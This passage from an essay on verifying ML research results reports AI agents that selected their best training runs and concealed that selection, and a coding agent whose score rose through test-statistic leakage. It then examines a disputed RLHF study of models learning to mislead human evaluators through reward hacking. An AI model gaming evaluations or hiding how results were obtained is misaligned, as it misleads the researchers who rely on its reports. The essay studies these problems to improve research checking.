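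Judges disagreed even more sharply in an earlier *MLR-Bench* comparison of two research systems. The Gemini judge gave AI Scientist V2 an overall score of 5.0 and the benchmark's own agent 2.2, while the Claude judge gave them 3.5 and 5.7. The same Claude model had also run the experiments for the benchmark's agent. One comparison on ten tasks can't establish favoritism, but it is a good reason to use at least one judge that had no part in the work under review.

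### Real numbers from selected runs

A number can be fully traceable to a real run and still be misleading. InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen for the research organization Epoch AI, tested whether agents could improve AI training methods. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed selection that the task didn't allow.

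The program described above would not reject such a number, since a real run produced it and the description may be accurate. Only a complete list of runs would reveal the selection, and agents can launch dozens of runs without anyone watching.

The experiment itself can also be wrong, even when every reported number matches the log. Miyai and colleagues found that their coding agent sometimes improved its score by normalizing each batch of test images using that batch's own statistics. The task was to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones, and each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the statistics revealed information about the answer.

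### How far this applies to preference training

None of the fifteen problems in *Into the Unknown* involves training a language model on preferences, and most are in other sciences. The ten *MLR-Bench* experiments are closer in subject but used a much older agent. So there is no good estimate of how often current agents misreport RLHF or DPO results, and it would be a mistake to apply the 21 passes out of 135 to those results.

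The same kinds of error are still likely, and some features of preference training could make them more common. A single project can produce raw and length-controlled win rates for several judges, seeds and values of $\beta$, all with similar names and scores, so an agent that picks the wrong field will get a believable number. PPO runs also fail often, which gives an agent many chances to substitute a result for the missing one.

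Many teams that do preference training already use experiment trackers, which is a practical advantage. If every table cell includes a run identifier, a program can look up the value directly instead of guessing its source from shared words. It can also check the whole numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues excluded, such as a claim of five training seeds when the tracker lists only four. They suggest that automatically inserting values from result files would prevent most of the misattribution they saw. This is plausible but untested. A script that points to the wrong run will insert the wrong number every time, although the printed identifier would let a reader find the mistake.

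## How to check a reported result, with a worked case

Even if every number in a paper comes from the right run, the run may differ from the experiment its authors describe. A reader can look for such differences in seven steps, with the cheap ones first:

1. State the claim in a sentence or two, including any conditions attached to it.
2. Find the run, checkpoint and evaluation behind the number.
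3. Compare the paper with the code, starting once from each.
4. Read some raw inputs and outputs, exactly as the models received and produced them.
5. Test a trivial explanation, such as a model that gives the same answer to every question.
6. Rerun the cheapest part that could change the conclusion.
7. Change one suspect setting and leave everything else alone.

The first five steps require no training, and a serious fault at any of them may make the rest unnecessary.

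The dispute over an RLHF paper from ICLR 2025 illustrates the steps. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training had made their models more persuasive but no more accurate. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on that work but ended up disputing it.

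### The claim and the human study

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately prompt or train into a model. They claim that it emerges under "a standard RLHF pipeline". Readers have to check that claim against the training setup, because the human study can only test whether the models became more persuasive.

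The experiments used two tasks. In question answering, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. The stories came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens. In programming, the model had to write Python code to solve a problem from the APPS dataset.

For question answering, the team trained one model with a task-specific reward model, which imitated earlier human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The team used PPO to train the models, which had 7 billion parameters.

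People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Setting | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
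| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per task given the sampling method. With that many questions, the rise of 24.1 points is about 3.5 standard errors and the rise of 18.3 points about 2.7, so chance variation in the questions is unlikely to explain them. Most evaluators also made more errors after RLHF, and paired tests across evaluators gave $p$-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Less effort doesn't explain the change either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the new model's programs.

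The human study is therefore good evidence that these particular models had become more convincing when wrong. It can't show how much the effect would vary between training seeds, because the paper describes only one RLHF model for each setting.

### Finding the run and comparing paper with code

Wen and colleagues published their code, and in October 2024 the first author posted the trained programming model on a page called *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The code included an SFT checkpoint but not the program that trained it, so Chandna and colleagues had to rebuild that stage from the original team's descriptions. The paper doesn't give a run identifier for the 65.1% in the table, so outsiders can narrow down which run produced it but can't be sure.

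*SciCoQA* (2026), a dataset of mismatches between papers and code, sorts them into three types. The code may do something different from what the paper describes, leave out a step the paper describes, or include an important step the paper doesn't mention. A reader who only checks each statement in the paper against the code will miss the unmentioned steps, so finding them requires going through the code and looking for each step in the paper.

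Language models can do some of this work. *Dude* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches in both directions, but the system also filters out code details that seem to have little relevance to the paper, and a token limit could easily seem irrelevant. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports 238 contradictions from another agent-assisted search, including a learning rate that was ten times higher in the code than in the paper. No person has validated these findings, and they exclude choices that a paper doesn't mention.

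Chandna and colleagues found two such choices in the code for the question-answering experiments. The program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. The reward model received none of the story and scored the policy's response using only the question and the two options.

Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions either choice. That is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs and doesn't include the story. But the same table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so most readers would assume that the table was abbreviated.

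The paper also has a harmless slip in its formula for the human error rate. The formula compares the correct answer with the *training* reward, but the text beside it describes a comparison with the human verdict. The evaluation code would show which one the team calculated.

### Reading what the models saw and wrote

Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code and reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They also looked at the answers, even though the curve matched. The trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, though the letter varied between runs. The official SFT checkpoint already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions, which the original team hadn't known.

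This led them to the truncation. To measure how much the truncation mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to identify the correct answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened version insufficient for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories. With the full text, it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly, so it could understand the stories, but that doesn't prove it was equally good at recognizing missing evidence.

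A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of $0.136 + 0.864 \times 0.5$, or about 57%. This is a rough estimate of the best possible result, and the real maximum is probably somewhat higher, because a shortened story can contain a helpful clue without settling the question. Even so, RLHF had little room to make this model more accurate.

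Truncation was milder in programming. The code limited prompts to 384 tokens, which cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. (The summary of the re-examination gives about 35% for whole prompts, including their tests.) Responses had the same limit, which may have led the policy to write denser programs that are harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues don't expect this to explain most of the programming result, and they didn't rerun that experiment.

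### Testing a trivial explanation

A policy that always answers "B" scores 50% on two-choice questions if the correct answers are evenly split. Chandna and colleagues report that the original model's accuracy was about 52% before PPO and about 50% after it. The finding that RLHF didn't improve accuracy may therefore just mean that the policy had settled on one letter and learned to argue for it.

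The 98% figure comes from reruns, not from the model that people judged. Counting the letters in the answers from the human study would show whether that model behaved the same way, and would take a few minutes if the original team still has the files.

Wen and colleagues had run their own check by training another model with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, which they took as a sign that their RLHF program worked. This was a sensible test of the training algorithm, but it used the answer key in place of the reward model, so it couldn't reveal that the reward model was missing the story.

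### The changed experiment

Chandna and colleagues then trained a new policy with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the policy in the original experiment had to answer first.

Reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original result. The re-examination reports that accuracy rose from 36% to 70% in one place and from 49% to 72% in another. The 36% starting point is well below chance for a two-choice task, perhaps because some responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. If so, part of the 34-point gain came from learning to finish in the required format, and the 23-point gain is a fairer estimate.

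They also ran an ablation that took the full story away again but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts:

| | Shortened story for the policy, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Reward rises, accuracy stays near chance | Reward rises, accuracy reaches at least 70% |

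The bottom row is good evidence that the full story made accurate answers possible. It doesn't support the re-examination's further claim that the missing text was the sole cause of the reward hacking (a rise in reward without the intended improvement). Accuracy no longer fell even with the text still missing, so the new model or prompts must have had some effect.

Whether the ablation removed reward hacking depends on the definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count it only if accuracy falls as the reward rises. Wen and colleagues looked for approval that rose out of proportion to accuracy, and a policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance could still fit that description.

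The table lacks an experiment that changes only the amount of story text in the prompts. An average QuALITY story doesn't fit in Llama 2's context window, but six times as much text as it was given would. Training with about 3,000 tokens of story in both the policy's and the reward model's prompts would show whether the original effect still appears. Separate runs could then give the longer text to only one of the two models at a time.

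More changed than the table shows. The new prompts describe a fact checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story, which helps the reward model detect invented evidence. The team also retuned the learning rate, its schedule and the KL penalty for Llama 3.1. These changes are reasonable for building a better pipeline, but they make it harder to tell why the result changed.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested only the general reward model, changed the language model and the prompts together, and didn't repeat the human study. Each run needed about eight A100 graphics processors for three days, and they could do only one at a time. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment as evidence of how strongly those incentives act in ordinary RLHF.

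The missing human study matters most, because the original claim is about people. Repeating that study would have taken only 12.5 hours of judging, at three minutes for each of 250 answers, and at most $750 in payments, at the original rate of up to $3 per judgement. Evaluators would also have had to be recruited and trained.

### The original authors' reply

The re-examination includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, which the version on ICLR's 2026 blog-post track leaves out. They stand by their claim and defend the experiment on three grounds.

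They say they used flawed reward models on purpose, to study what happens when supervision is flawed. They didn't prompt the policy to deceive people, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They argue that a hackable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, since preference models and automatic metrics are hackable too. They also think the reward models' flaws differ enough from those of real people to call the deception of people unintended.

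They defend truncation as realistic because popular reinforcement learning libraries, including trlx, which they used, commonly truncate text. Frontier laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies can't.

They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person who has too little time to check a long article. Earlier research on weak supervision had also used judges with less information than the model they were judging. They did not intend to put the judge at an adversarial disadvantage. They add that intentionality is a spectrum, that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line, and that it is worth studying how details such as truncation affect deception.

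They are right that the result was unintended. Nothing in the code or the paper shows that anyone wanted the policy to mislead people, although Chandna and colleagues suggest that the experiment belongs with studies that induce deception on purpose. But an experiment with an unintended result can still use an unusual pipeline.

The defense of truncation is weaker. The fact that many training programs cut long texts doesn't make it normal to train on questions that are mostly unanswerable after the cut. A company with limited memory could use shorter stories or keep the essential text, as Huang and colleagues did with the Reddit prompts.

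The argument about busy judges is stronger, because people in the study couldn't read a whole story in three minutes. At an ordinary reading speed they would get through perhaps 700 words, about a fifth of it. But they could search for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in one of the earlier studies had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Wen and colleagues did show that their programming reward correlated with human judgement at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. Measuring the same correlation for a question-answering reward model with no story would directly test whether it resembles a hurried person.

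If the flaws were part of the design, the paper should have described them. It contrasts its own experiments with ones that depend on unusual engineering, and readers couldn't have known how little text the models were given. The question-answering experiment still shows something useful, though it is narrower than a finding about standard RLHF. A policy trained against a judge that had no access to the evidence became better at misleading people who did have access.

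### Records that would have exposed each problem

| Problem | Record | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Stories cut to 482 tokens | Number of shortened stories, and one complete policy prompt as text | Before training |
| Reward model without the story | One complete reward-model input as text | Before training |
| Nearly every answer the same letter | Share of "A" and "B" answers, for the SFT checkpoint and during PPO | Before and during PPO |
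| Programming problems cut at 384 tokens | Number of shortened prompts | Before training |
| Programs cut at 384 tokens | Share of responses that reach the limit | During PPO |

None of these records requires an extra training run, and the conference checklists don't list any of them by name. A configuration file with the line `max_prompt_length: 384` would not have been enough by itself, because the number looks ordinary until someone counts the prompts that exceed it.

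Printing an input is particularly effective because the reader doesn't have to suspect a problem beforehand. Anyone who saw a question about a story with no story above it would notice that the story was missing.

### How much to demand when runs are expensive

Each of the new runs took about 576 GPU-hours. Running three seeds for each of the four cells in the table above would take 6,912 GPU-hours, or 36 days on the same eight processors. If every criticism required such a test, this one could not have been published. The same rule for original papers would exclude most university groups.

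Reviewers can't be expected to retrain anything in the few weeks they have. ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, about four each, for 13,763 papers that received a decision. One run of this size for every paper would take almost eight million GPU-hours, though many papers would need far less.

A good argument against holding costly experiments to lower standards is that readers would have to take the results that are hardest to check on trust. Other researchers may build on those results for a long time before anyone checks them. The paper by Wen and colleagues appeared in September 2024, but the re-examination did not appear until December 2025, partly because Chandna and colleagues had trouble getting enough computing time.

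Coding agents could make reruns less work. In a 2026 challenge organized by Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so one agent's verdict is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting a result.

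Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026* requires agents in the challenge to identify a paper's claims before trying to reproduce them. A small imitation of an experiment is acceptable only if the real one is unavailable or infeasible, and participants must label it as an imitation and explain what prevented them from running the original.

One entry on the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* site shows why the label matters. The original paper, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, is about deception that develops during reinforcement learning. The participant had access to a commercial model only through an interface that doesn't allow training, and tested it on five mathematics problems. The model solved two, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 77%. The rerun took little effort, but no score could have counted for or against the paper, so the entry correctly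 marks the claim about training as inconclusive.

People who do more decisive checks also need somewhere to publish them. NeurIPS now invites reproducibility papers that include "rigorous confirmation of prior results", a broader category than TMLR's certification for reproduction studies covers.

A fair standard would treat records and repetitions separately. Complete records cost little at any scale, so every team should keep them and publish as much as privacy and secrecy allow. At a minimum, the records should include one complete input for each model, truncation counts, the distribution of any categorical answers, the number of runs tried, and every response and verdict from the final evaluation. Repetitions become more expensive as models grow, so readers can reasonably expect fewer of them for larger models, but papers with fewer repetitions should make narrower claims.

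| Experiment | Repetitions and checks to report | Claim they can support |
|---|---|---|
| Small: hours on one GPU | At least five training seeds for both the method and its baseline, equal tuning, and separate tests of each suspect setting | The method does better on average in this setup |
| Medium: days on about eight GPUs | Three seeds for the main comparison, or one run with the spread measured on a smaller model; one test of the most suspect setting | The difference is larger than the measured or estimated spread |
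| Very large: weeks on hundreds of GPUs or more | One run with its interruptions and changes, repeated evaluations, and smaller experiments on the main choices | This model behaved in this way |

The boundaries are rough, and a medium experiment for one laboratory may be the largest that another can run. An experiment's cost matters relative to the team's resources, so authors should report both the GPU-hours they used and the repetitions they lacked the resources to run.

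Estimating the spread on a smaller model is better than having no estimate, but the estimate can be too high or too low. A team that saw the collapses among the smallest models in the Reddit experiment would have expected far more failures at the larger sizes than occurred. A short run on a small model would not have predicted Marin's late loss spikes.

A company that trains a very large model can rarely let outsiders repeat the training, but it can let them repeat the evaluation and let an auditor read the decoded inputs. If it releases only the final win rate, readers should treat that number as the company's own estimate.
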